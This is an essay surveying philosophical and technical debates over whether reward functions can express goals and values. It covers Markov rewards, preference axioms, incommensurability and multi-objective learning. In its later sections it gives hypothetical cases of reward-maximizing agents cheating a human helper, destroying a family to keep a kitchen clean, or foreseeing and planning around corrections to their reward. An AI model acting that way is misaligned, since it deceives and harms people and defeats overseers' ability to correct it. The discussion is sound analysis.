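They also describe a simpler kind of failure, where two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Imagine two butlers who both serve honestly for life, although one would have emptied the safe if anyone had ever left it open. Both produce the same histories, so no reward can rank the honest one higher. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases before stating their axioms, by assuming that preferences between policies depend only on the histories those policies produce. This is reasonable if a goal concerns what happens, but it is a substantial assumption if the question was about character or whether a machine is trustworthy, since people who ask this want to know what it would do in situations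 that have not come up.

### Fair shares, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank imperfect policies correctly, as well as putting the right policy first, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. They find that Markov rewards fail this standard for almost all tasks in three families.

The first family involves several objectives. Suppose a robot nurse can give Ana 10 hours of care and Ben none, give Ben 10 hours and Ana none, or give each of them 4 hours and lose the rest to travel. A designer who cares most about the worse-off patient prefers 4 hours each. If an hour of Ana's care is worth v and an hour of Ben's is worth w, both positive, the three policies score 10v, 10w and 4(v + w). The larger of 10v and 10w is always at least 5(v + w), so the equal split never scores highest.

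Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can replace several rewards only when the goal amounts to a weighted sum of them. They compare this result with the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from assumptions about how a group's preferences depend on those of its members. Harsanyi's theorem has long been part of the debate over utilitarianism, so a designer who combines several people's interests in one Markov reward has adopted a controversial view about distribution, perhaps without noticing. The designer could track each patient's hours and make each additional hour worth less, which might favour the equal split, but this would be a new goal with its own rate for trading Ana's hours against Ben's.

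Attitudes to risk are another problem. A cautious person might prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this caution with a curve that flattens out, such as the square root, which scores the certain 5 at about 2.24 and the gamble at about 1.66. These preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all sequences of states and actions the same way, their returns can differ only by a scale factor and a constant, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more. So no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root of another's. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already collected, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that unless the state records it.

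The third family is what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do and not just what it does. Their example is instructing an agent to always be able to return to where it started. A designer can write a Markov reward that expresses this for any one environment by working out which states the agent can return from. Leike and colleagues could subtract 10 points when a box got stuck in a corner because they had designed the room and knew which moves were irreversible. But no single reward expresses the instruction in every environment, and Skalse and Abate object that much of the point of reinforcement learning is to let agents pursue a task in environments that nobody has mapped in advance.

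Machines may still be able to learn such tasks. Skalse and Abate cite specialized algorithms for some tasks in all three families and sketch more general ones. Their theorems show that a single Markov reward can't express every goal, which is a reason against recasting every goal in that format but not against formal methods in general.

### Two ways to save the hypothesis

A defender of the reward hypothesis can drop the requirement that the reward be Markov. If it may depend on the entire history, Bowling and colleagues point out that the first four axioms are enough. After a history h, let the reward for the next step t be the change in utility:

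r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

These rewards sum to the utility of the final history, because all the other terms cancel. A policy that maximizes the expected sum therefore maximizes expected utility, so the hypothesis holds "trivially", as Bowling and colleagues say.

The designer needs u to write this reward, and u already scores every possible history. With 10 possible observations and 4 actions, there are about 10,000 trillion histories that are ten steps long. Anyone who has scored them all has already decided when a promise outweighs a trip to the cinema, and the reward only divides each history's score among its steps. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

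Often a designer needs to record only a little of the past. The driving rule requires a record of which side the car took first, and Ann's case requires a record of her promises. Such repairs are useful because they show which facts about the past matter to the goal. The general argument that some history-dependent reward must exist applies to every goal that satisfies the four axioms, so it can't be used to identify those facts for a particular goal.

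The other way to save the hypothesis starts with the behaviour the designer wants. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a reward function is easy to write if the goal is to follow a particular policy that picks one definite action in each state. The agent gets +1 whenever it takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. Following the policy then earns the most reward, whatever the policy is.

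To write this reward, the designer has to know the right action in every state. Suppose people want to know when a machine should let them switch it off. This method gives the machine +1 for allowing shutdown when it should and −1 for allowing it when it shouldn't, which leaves "should" as unclear as before. The conversion therefore achieves nothing by the fourth test, which is whether people learn anything new from it. It may still help in training, since a learning algorithm needs some signal, but then the reward only conveys an answer that people reached by other means.

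The reward also ranks imperfect policies badly. It deducts as much for knocking a patient down the stairs as for taking a slightly slow route, so an agent that makes one deadly mistake can score higher than one that makes two harmless ones. And no Markov reward can make a random policy the only optimal one. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

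### Rewards as a language

If writing a reward presupposes a preference, we might think of rewards as a language for expressing preferences. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats rewards as the syntax of this language and preferences between policies as its semantics. Syntax is how words combine into sentences, and semantics is what the sentences mean. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the original and doubled rewards mean the same thing, just as "Rex chased the cat" means the same as "The cat was chased by Rex".

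One comparison of eleven languages for goals, including Markov rewards, rates eight of the other ten as more expressive. With temporal logic, for example, a designer can specify the order in which things should happen. A 2025 proposal by Davidson and colleagues represents goals as programs that produce rewards. Markov rewards, however, are well suited to dynamic programming, a method that breaks a long decision problem into single steps. Abel and Ho suspect that researchers chose the standard way of adding up rewards partly because it makes this computation easy. That is a good reason for an engineer to use it, but it isn't evidence that harm, fairness or loyalty has the same structure.

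Abel and colleagues proved that some finite environments have a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. A later paper overstates this result in one place by saying that every finite environment has such a set. An environment with a single state is a counterexample, because a designer can always give a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest.

### Do the axioms define a coherent goal?

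Defenders of the hypothesis can accept all these theorems and still say that nothing of value has been lost. They hold that the axioms state what makes a goal coherent, so anything that violates them is a confused goal or no goal at all. The case is strongest for transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the option they started with. Bowling and colleagues say that "no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences". One objection is that psychologists have repeatedly found people violating the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that people's behaviour is distinct from the goals they are pursuing.

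Independence is harder to defend. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its risk of being eaten at 10% or less. A safe patch offers 2 units of food and no risk, and a dangerous patch offers 10 units and a 20% risk. The animal prefers the safe patch because the dangerous one exceeds its limit. Now suppose there is an even chance that bad weather will keep it at home, with no food and no risk. Planning to visit the dangerous patch now carries a 10% risk, which is within the limit, and brings 5 units of food on average, compared with 1 for the safe patch. The animal therefore prefers the plan to visit the dangerous patch. Independence forbids this reversal, because bad weather leads to the same outcome under both plans.

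Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that many biological goals are constraints to satisfy, not quantities to maximize. An organism, for example, has to keep its temperature, acidity and other variables within lethal limits. They also argue that evolution violates the completeness axiom, because organisms in different niches have no common ranking. They do not contest the reward hypothesis "on its own terms", but use the axioms to show where evolution departs from it.

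The argument about completeness is a weak objection to the hypothesis, because evolution isn't an agent with preferences, and we can learn little about the goals of grass or grasshoppers from the lack of a ranking between them. The argument about independence works only if the limit applies to average risk. If the limit applies to what actually happens, such as the animal's temperature on a given day, a utility function over histories can give a low score to every history that crosses the limit.

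Bowling and colleagues reply more directly to the foraging example. If the weather turns out fine, the animal that planned to visit the dangerous patch now faces a 20% risk, so by its own standard it should go to the safe patch instead. They think this reversal is much harder to accept than giving up independence in the abstract, because what is best now should not depend on things that might have happened but didn't.

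This argument is convincing for one animal on one day, but less so for a company that limits the average risk across a thousand delivery robots. On any given day, some robots stay in and others go out, so both alternatives actually occur. The company can coherently let a few robots take a risk that it would not allow all of them to take.

Fairness raises a different difficulty. A hospital has one dose of a medicine and two equally ill patients, Ana and Ben, and has no preference about which of them recovers. Independence then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the dose to Ana. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Ben a chance. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi in 1967.

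A defender can reply that "Ana gets the dose after a fair toss" and "Ana gets the dose because the doctor picked her" are different histories, and that the utility function may score the first higher. That seems to describe what people care about. But if defenders may redescribe the outcomes whenever a preference seems to violate an axiom, the axiom excludes nothing. They have to say which differences between histories are allowed to matter, and the axioms don't settle this question about values.

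The fifth axiom has even less to do with coherence. Ann's preferences are consistent, and they violate the axiom only because the state does not include her promise. A robot that wants to smash as many vases as possible can satisfy all five axioms, so a goal can be coherent without being worth pursuing.

Completeness may be the most demanding of the axioms for questions about values, because it requires that any two options be either ranked or judged equally good. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that being indifferent between two options is not the same as having no preference, and cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared.

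## Can values that resist a common scale be turned into numbers?

People who choose between two options may not have ranked them or found them equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells a counterexample that the philosopher Joseph Raz gave in 1986. Someone can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because if they were, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, which seems wrong.

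Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument. Her own version compares a lawyer with a philosopher and adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. Let A be the legal career, B the other career, and A+ the legal career with the extra money. Suppose a function u gives every career a number, with higher numbers for better careers:

- Neither A nor B is better, so u(A) = u(B).
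- A+ is better than A, so u(A+) > u(A).
- It follows that u(A+) > u(B), which makes A+ better than B.

But A+ did not seem better than B. No choice of numbers avoids the contradiction, so anyone who accepts all three judgments has to reject the completeness axiom.

The same problem can arise in the data that developers use to train reward models. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that the most common model of human choice makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to an exponential function of its utility. Under that assumption, odds multiply. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, A and B, and nine out of ten prefer an improved answer, A+, to A. The model predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A+ over B. If A and B are like the two careers, the real split between A+ and B may stay close to even. *Why AI Safety Requires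 Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes data collectors for generally making people pick one option without letting them answer that the two are incomparable.

### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's usage, two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Incomparability is a stronger claim, that no positive relation of value holds between them. A difference in kind is not enough to establish either, since a brilliant career in music is plainly better than a dismal one in law.

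One reply to Raz is that one of the two careers may be better, but we can't tell which because nobody can foresee how a career will go. Chang answers with a case where there is little left to find out. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. A sceptic can accept that you aren't missing any fact about your own taste and still blame ignorance in the case of careers, because people can't judge careers with the same authority. The dispute matters to someone designing a reward, because more data may bring them closer to a correct number if the trouble is ignorance, but no such number exists if the options are incommensurable.

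Others blame vague language. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the matter. The philosopher John Broome argues that "better than" is vague in a similar way, so it may be neither true nor false that the musical career is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that Raz's kind of example cannot distinguish this vagueness from incomparability. The vagueness reply has the advantage of relying only on something everyone already accepts, but it is little help to a designer. There are many ways to make "better" precise, each with its own numbers, and the designer still has to choose one because the word's ordinary meaning doesn't determine which to use.

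Chang thinks the careers are comparable after all, by a fourth relation that she calls being "on a par". She supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they were not equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one she names Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly better than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks that one small change in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart is comparable with each sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo.

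This argument is less convincing than the first. Similar small steps seem to prove that a man with a full head of hair is bald, since one hair never makes the difference. Chang denies that her argument depends on vagueness, but not all critics accept this.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that if two options are incomparable, or if we don't know which is better, nothing in how they compare rules out tossing a coin, but that their being on a par never justifies a coin toss. She therefore wants machines to recognize when options are on a par and bring in a person. A designer would then need a way to tell parity from incomparability, and philosophers still disagree about which cases are which.

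Defenders of completeness also object that gaps in a ranking can cost money. Suppose a clarinettist swaps her career for a legal one, which she doesn't consider worse. She then swaps that for a musical career that is slightly worse than her first but, in her view, not worse than law. Now she would pay to get her first career back, which would leave her where she started with less money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen that blocks the loss with a rule against accepting any option worse than one already turned down. Under this rule, the clarinettist would refuse the second swap. The rule requires a memory of past offers, so a Markov reward could express it only if the state recorded them.

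### What a preference leaves out

Even when people can rank their options, the ranking omits their reasons. Since Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), philosophers have contrasted thin concepts, such as good and wrong, with thick ones, such as cruelty and courage. A thick concept combines evaluation with description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of selfishness. A selfish act is bad in some way, but not every bad act is selfish, because the person must also have put herself first.

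Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a preference conveys very little, since it only orders two options. Suppose two people mark down the same joke by the same amount, one because it is cruel and the other because it isn't funny. A funnier but equally cruel joke would please only the second person. If we don't know the reasons behind a preference, we are unlikely to predict how it extends to new cases.

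A designer can reply by scoring cruelty and funniness separately and feeding both scores into the reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this, but they object that adding the scores still assumes a common scale. They also doubt that concepts like these reduce to observable features. To judge whether an act was helpful, for example, you have to work out what the other person was trying to do.

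The second objection has less force against rewards that come from language models. A language model judging answers against a rubric can apply the word "cruel" to a new joke, often sensibly, without anyone having listed the features of cruelty. The thick concept helps to determine the reward, although the learning algorithm receives only a number. How much this matters may depend on an old dispute about whether the descriptive part of a thick concept can be separated from the evaluative part. If it can, a designer could in principle detect cruelty by description and then attach a penalty. Otherwise, the judge needs some grasp of why people condemn cruelty to recognize it.

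Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three stages. People evaluate the options under each concept, weigh the results against each other as far as they can, which may leave some options unranked, and then decide. For AI systems, they propose replacing preferences as the target with standards suited to a system's role, such as that of an assistant. The people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. They accept a single reward for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost. Under this proposal, the people negotiating the standards still face hard comparisons. For example, a good assistant should be both honest and kind, so they will have to address cases where it can't be both.

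### Several rewards instead of one

Researchers in reinforcement learning have raised the problem too. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude that a reward function can express only goals that treat everything as comparable. It can't express a goal on which happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast, have no common measure. It also can't express some cautious attitudes to risk, because they violate the independence axiom. They don't want to abandon rewards, but they ask designers to be aware of what a reward function leaves out and to consider other ways of describing goals, such as constraints and logical conditions.

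When Abel presented the paper in March 2026, Michael DeWeese replied that brains have a common currency, roughly the chemical dopamine, for things as different as walking on the beach and eating an apple. Hadi reports this reply in a write-up also called *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) had already argued in *Scalar reward is not enough* that the exchange rates of any such currency change with circumstances, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. A common currency would also only explain how an animal chooses. A coin toss produces a choice too, without making the chosen option better.

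Vamplew and colleagues respond to the 2021 claim that reward is enough for intelligence by proposing to give the agent a vector of rewards, a list with one number for each objective. The study of agents that learn from such lists is called multi-objective reinforcement learning. One reason to keep the numbers separate is that adding them up can hide a compromise between objectives.

Suppose a care home is choosing how a monitoring system should behave at night, and scores three policies for safety and privacy. The last three columns show each policy's weighted sum when safety gets a weight of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 and privacy gets the remaining weight.

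| Policy | Safety | Privacy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras everywhere | 9 | 1 | 2.6 | 5 | 7.4 |
| No cameras | 1 | 9 | 7.4 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Cameras at the doors only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No other weight would give the compromise the highest score, because one of the extremes always scores at least 5 and the compromise always scores 4. For the same reason, no weighting of Ana's and Ben's hours made the robot nurse divide its time equally. Yet neither extreme beats the compromise on both counts, so all three policies lie on the Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. The front here is concave, which means that on a graph the compromise sits below the straight line between the extremes. If door cameras scored 6 on both counts, the front would bulge outwards, and any safety weight between 0.375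 and 0.625 would give them the highest score.

An agent that keeps the scores separate could instead choose the policy whose lower score is highest, or the most private policy with a safety score of at least 4. Either rule selects the door cameras.

A good reply in defense of weighted sums is that the home could alternate between nights with cameras everywhere and nights with none, which would average 5 for safety and 5 for privacy. If only averages matter, door cameras are a poor compromise, and the weighted sum correctly rejects them. But the residents would be under full surveillance on half their nights and have almost no protection on the rest. Someone has to decide whether the home should balance safety and privacy every night or only over the year.

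Vamplew and colleagues add that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering, such as one in which safety always comes first and privacy only breaks ties. But if scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the designer can multiply safety by 11 and add privacy, so that one point of safety outweighs the entire privacy scale. Their claim holds if scores can take any value between 0 and 10, because every level of safety would then need its own stretch of the number line to hold the levels of privacy. These stretches can't overlap, so each would contain at least one fraction that the others don't, and there are more levels of safety than fractions.

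The concave front shows that weighted sums are a poor formula for some goals, but Raz's objection is different. Ranking every policy by its lower score satisfies completeness and gives each policy a single number. But it assumes that a 4 for safety and a 4 for privacy represent the same amount of something, which a person who finds the two incommensurable denies. The list of scores avoids that assumption only until the agent has to act.

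### Who chooses the weights?

Vamplew and colleagues do not think engineers should choose the trade-offs alone, since most are neither ethicists nor lawyers and may not bear responsibility for how others use the system. In their scheme, the agent learns the best policy for each of many possible trade-offs, an overseer helps select one, and people review the results and adjust the choice. If priorities change, the agent can often switch policies without retraining. It can also detect a new trade-off. If a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, an agent that has never weighed an animal's safety against lost production could call someone or shut down.

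*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) contrasts self-driving cars, where engineers set the weights, with work on allocating donated livers, where researchers let policy makers choose among the options on the Pareto front. Wang also notes that the multi-objective approach leaves a gap, because a Pareto front shows that neither of two policies beats the other on every count, but not whether they are equally good or incommensurable. If they are equally good, a small improvement to either one should decide between them.

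Wang suggests training several reward models and ranking one option above another only if all of them agree. Suppose the legal career scores 8 for income and 3 for artistic satisfaction, and the musical career scores 3 and 8. One model gives income a weight of 0.4 and another gives it 0.6, with the remaining weight on artistic satisfaction. The first model ranks the musical career higher and the second ranks the legal career higher, so neither career is ranked above the other.

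| Career | Income weight 0.4 | Income weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Law with a raise (income 8.5) | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Music | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Both models score law higher with the raise than without it, but one ranks both versions of law above music and the other ranks both below it. Together, the models therefore reproduce all of Raz's judgments, which a single number per career could not do. Rabinowicz, who works on the logic of value, likewise allows that vectors of numbers might represent options that single numbers cannot. A large enough raise, such as one that brings the income score to 11, still puts law ahead of music in both models.

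The result now depends on which models the developer chooses. Adding one with an income weight of 0.1 will make more choices count as hard, and removing the 0.4 model will make this choice easy. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values like liberty and equality have no correct weights because they have no common measure. The paper adds that written principles don't avoid the problem, since a system that follows them must still decide which has priority. Even if Berlin is right, some weights can be less reasonable than others. People who can't say how much privacy is worth a given amount of safety may still agree that some exchange rates are absurd, and a developer can leave out models that use them. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) recommends constraints or lexicographic orderings where "hard priorities apply", which still requires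 someone to decide where they apply.

A system that recognized a hard choice would still have to decide what to do. In Chang's view, a person who finds law and music on a par can commit to music, and the commitment itself gives her a reason to stay with it. Wang argues that no known technique lets a learning system resolve a hard choice by deliberating, because such a system cannot change its own goals. It can pick at random or ask a person. But if it must act immediately, for example to stop a parrot from flying into machinery, there may be no time to ask.

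## Does "reward is enough" say anything about what is worth valuing?

Vamplew and colleagues proposed giving agents a list of rewards in response to four DeepMind researchers who thought a single number was sufficient. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as ways of getting reward. Readers could easily take the title to mean that reward is also enough to determine what an agent should care about.

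### From acorns to intelligence

A squirrel that needs to avoid hunger has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, decide where to bury them and remember where they are. It also helps to mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. AI researchers have often treated perception, planning, memory and social intelligence as separate problems, each with its own measure of success. Silver and colleagues think that one measure, how well the squirrel stays fed, explains why it has all these abilities and why they work together. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

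1. An agent with limited memory and computing power receives a reward that depends on what it does in its environment.
2. In a complex environment, no agent can collect much reward without perception, memory, planning and so on.
3. An agent that does collect a lot of reward must therefore have these abilities, even if nobody rewarded them directly.
4. Many different rewards would have this effect, because very different goals require similar abilities.

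The other main example in "Reward is enough" is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. It would have to recognize dirty utensils, remember where they belong, follow conversations to predict the next mess, and encourage young children to be less messy.

Step 3 follows easily from step 2, so most of the argument depends on how much the environment demands. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that agents could learn such behaviour by trial and error. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and nothing before the end. It learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had programmed separately. Silver and colleagues admit that such games are much simpler than the natural world and don't guarantee that an agent would learn quickly enough elsewhere.

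"Reward is enough" also sets aside an easy way of making its hypothesis true, which is to reward an ability directly, for example with a point for each object the agent identifies. It hypothesizes that abilities appear even when the agent isn't directly rewarded for them.

### Three claims about reward

People often run together three claims:

- Expression: a reward function can express any goal.
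- Ability: maximizing a reward can produce any ability associated with intelligence.
- Value: whatever earns reward is worth pursuing.

The claim about expression is Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing with their own. They argue for the claim about ability but not the claim about value, and one of their examples is a good reason to reject the claim about value. An agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects might learn to navigate, understand the tides, invent machinery and run a corporation. If learning to collect pebbles can produce these abilities, an agent's intelligence is no evidence that its goal is worth pursuing.

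Reward may be enough to produce moral understanding, which is an ability too, but an agent can have that understanding and still cheat when cheating brings more reward. Suppose the pebble collector has a human helper who brings it 5 pebbles a day as long as it gives her what it promised. By cheating her it would gain 40 pebbles that day, but she would never come back. Honesty is worth 5 + 5γ + 5γ² + …, or 5/(1 − γ), which is more than 40 only if the discount factor γ is above 0.875. If γ is 0.8, the collector will cheat her, and if it understands what a promise is and why people resent being cheated, it will use that understanding to cheat her more effectively.

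A designer could reward keeping promises, but the reward would then reflect a value the designer already held. The argument about squirrels would not support that value.

### Why one reward may not be enough

Glukhov (2022) points out in *Reward is not enough* that the kitchen robot could keep the kitchen clean forever by destroying the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. This robot would still need excellent perception and planning, so the example barely weakens the claim about ability, but it does show that the family wants more than cleanliness. Glukhov concludes that somebody has to tell the robot what it must not do, and recheck those rules when the family gets a parakeet or has a baby.

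Silver and colleagues allow rewards to come from human feedback, which would cover goals that nobody can define in advance. But Glukhov thinks it absurd to expect a robot to learn by trial and error that it must not kill. The robot would get the feedback only after it had killed someone. Even where feedback does work, the standard for what to reward comes from the people giving it.

Glukhov also compares the hypothesis with *Homo economicus*, the economist's model of a person who always maximizes gain. The typical innovator can expect little or no financial reward, since most of the benefit goes to the rest of society, yet people keep innovating. Many criminals would earn more over a lifetime in legal work. These examples count against the idea that people maximize income, but Silver and colleagues never proposed that. They could count a sense of calling as part of the innovator's reward.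 However, if they may add whatever would explain each choice, no choice could be evidence against their hypothesis.

Glukhov also compares "Reward is enough" with behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by an individual's history of rewards and punishments. Silver and colleagues say that their agents differ because they can build and use an internal state. Glukhov replies that even radical behaviourists accepted internal states and merely thought them secondary. The two approaches do resemble each other, but modern reinforcement learning also makes predictions about what happens inside the brain, and evidence supports some of them. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons respond to outcomes that are better or worse than the animal expected much as one learning algorithm predicts.

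Other critics doubt that one reward is enough even within a single mind. A young songbird has to learn to sing and also has to decide how long to practise. If only good singing is rewarding, a bird that sings badly gets little reward from practising and may go looking for food instead, although it needs the practice most. The bird does better with two signals, one that rewards the movements that produce a good song and another that makes practice more attractive when the song is poor. Some parts of a mind, such as eyesight, should not learn from reward at all, because a hiker whose eyesight adapted to whatever felt best would soon stop seeing snakes.

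Silver and colleagues can answer that a bird with enough foresight would practise for the sake of later rewards. They also allow an agent's internal reward to differ from the overall goal it serves, and they count reproductive success as a reward that drove the evolution of intelligence. If evolution counts as the maximizer, the hypothesis is hard to deny, since evolution did produce intelligent animals. But we then learn much less from it about how to build intelligence. If a bird has several reward signals of its own besides the one evolution maximizes, it is also hard to say which would determine what is good for the bird.

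The claim about value becomes harder to defend when several people are involved. Silver and colleagues treat other people as part of the agent's environment, and compare their changing behaviour to a jammed door that opens only after several attempts. That may be enough for predicting people, but a system that serves many of them also has to decide how much each person's wishes count. In *Reward is not enough*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert accepts that a single reward may be a reasonable model of one person but doubts that it can work for a whole society. If a social media company could measure its users' dopamine, should it give priority to those with the highest peaks? Lambert wants users to be able to state their own goals, and thinks some problems may be better left unoptimized.

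### Rewards from the world

If, as the theory holds, almost any reward can produce intelligence, even one for collecting pebbles, designers still have to choose a reward that makes the intelligence useful. Silver and Sutton (2025) address this problem in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* by contrasting rewards based on people's advance judgments with "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts. For example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, or someone can bake the cake and say how it tastes. An agent that depends on the expert's judgment gets no credit for a good recipe the expert underrates, so it can't go far beyond what experts already know.

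Silver and Sutton list dozens of possible signals, including profit, exam results, energy use, pain and "likes". They accept that an agent maximizing just one of these would be hard to direct towards what people want, so they suggest training a neural network to turn signals into a reward that suits each user's request. For "improve my fitness", the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The agent would maximize this reward, while a slower process would adjust the combination to increase the user's reported satisfaction.

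Grounding makes the measurements objective, but it doesn't determine how to combine them. Suppose an evening walk adds 5,000 steps but takes away an hour of sleep, and the reward gives one point per 1,000 steps. The assistant will recommend the walk if the reward values an hour of sleep at less than 5 points. Counting steps accurately doesn't determine what that value should be.

User feedback is a reasonable way to set such weights, and it lets users change their minds. But users may be happiest with an assistant that never mentions their sleep. And if the assistant recommends using a treadmill at midnight, the neighbours' feedback doesn't count towards the reward. Silver and Sutton note that one could treat the user's feedback as the agent's overall objective. Anyone who thought this objective captured what is good would need to argue that satisfying the user is good, and Silver and Sutton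 don't argue that in their case for learning from experience.

Silver and Sutton do discuss what happens if the reward is wrong. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI that maximizes paperclips uses up the whole Earth to make them. Silver and Sutton say that signs of human concern could prompt a change to the reward function before this happens, much as people revise the targets they set for one another, but they add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

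Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that agents of this kind could become superhumanly capable, but argues that Silver and Sutton have no workable way to give them good motives. He imagines their system choosing weights for a hundred signals, and calls the options a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every set of weights would make a powerful agent dangerous, a clever method for choosing among them would not help. For example, an agent rewarded for a user's fitness might prefer to force the user to exercise forever.

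Byrnes supports this with examples but doesn't prove that every combination is dangerous. He accepts that developers can notice bad behaviour in today's agents and correct the reward. He expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, but Silver and Sutton's answer about paperclips depends on the correction arriving in time.

Byrnes also explains why an agent could learn all about human values without sharing them. An agent that watches a man queue for ice cream learns what he wants and how queueing gets it for him, but it has no reason to join the queue unless it already wants ice cream. Most people are also somewhat inclined to follow the example of those they like, which Byrnes attributes to social drives in the brain's own reward function. He thinks that a reward function that would make an AI compassionate probably exists, but that nobody yet knows how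 to write it.

Silver and Sutton, who wrote "Era of Experience", now each run a company based on its approach. Silver leads Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that it is valued at $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls it an "anti-LLM" developer, meaning that it rejects large language models as the route to intelligence. Sutton left the company Keen in July to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, Constantin reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026). In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, with his cofounder Khurram Javed, Sutton estimates that language models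 account for roughly a quarter of intelligence.

### What is reward in people?

A programmer can decide what an artificial agent's reward is, but no one does this for people. Haas (2022), in *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind*, discusses this problem, which the neuroscientists Juechems and Summerfield call the paradox of reward. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace reach the brain as sensations, so the brain has to give them value. Haas leaves open how it does this. Evolution may have provided mechanisms that turn some sensations into rewards. People may also set themselves goals, such as getting married, and feel rewarded as they get closer to them.

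Haas distinguishes reward from expected value, the reward an agent can expect later. Drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself, while grinding the beans has value only because it leads to the coffee. The philosophers Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly had argued that to want something for its own sake is to represent it as a reward. Haas's theory of desire adds expected value, so it also covers wanting to grind the beans. Both theories concern what it is to want something, and someone who accepts either can still ask whether the thing is worth wanting.

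The same goes for moral judgments. In 2023 Haas and Sutton discussed the reward hypothesis in public, and Taha reports in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* that they agreed the hypothesis has a fundamental role in moral thinking. One example was that people pick up their litter partly because others approve. That may explain why people came to think littering is wrong, but people can win approval for cruelty too, so approval doesn't show that this judgment is right.

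In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that reward is not the only place to look for a person's values. Aronowitz's example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She no longer cares about keeping meat and dairy apart, but she still plans meals by asking herself "meat or dairy?" If she asked "spicy or mild?" instead, she might end up eating something else. In Aronowitz's view, some of Masha's old values survive in how she divides up her options, so she is ambivalent about her former way of life.

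In people, these divisions come from language, culture and personal history as well as from what they find rewarding. In one experiment, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which matches a difference between the two languages. A defender of reward could say that the divisions reflect only what an agent finds rewarding. Aronowitz accepts this for a robot whose designer fixes the reward for escaping a maze and then works out the most useful map.

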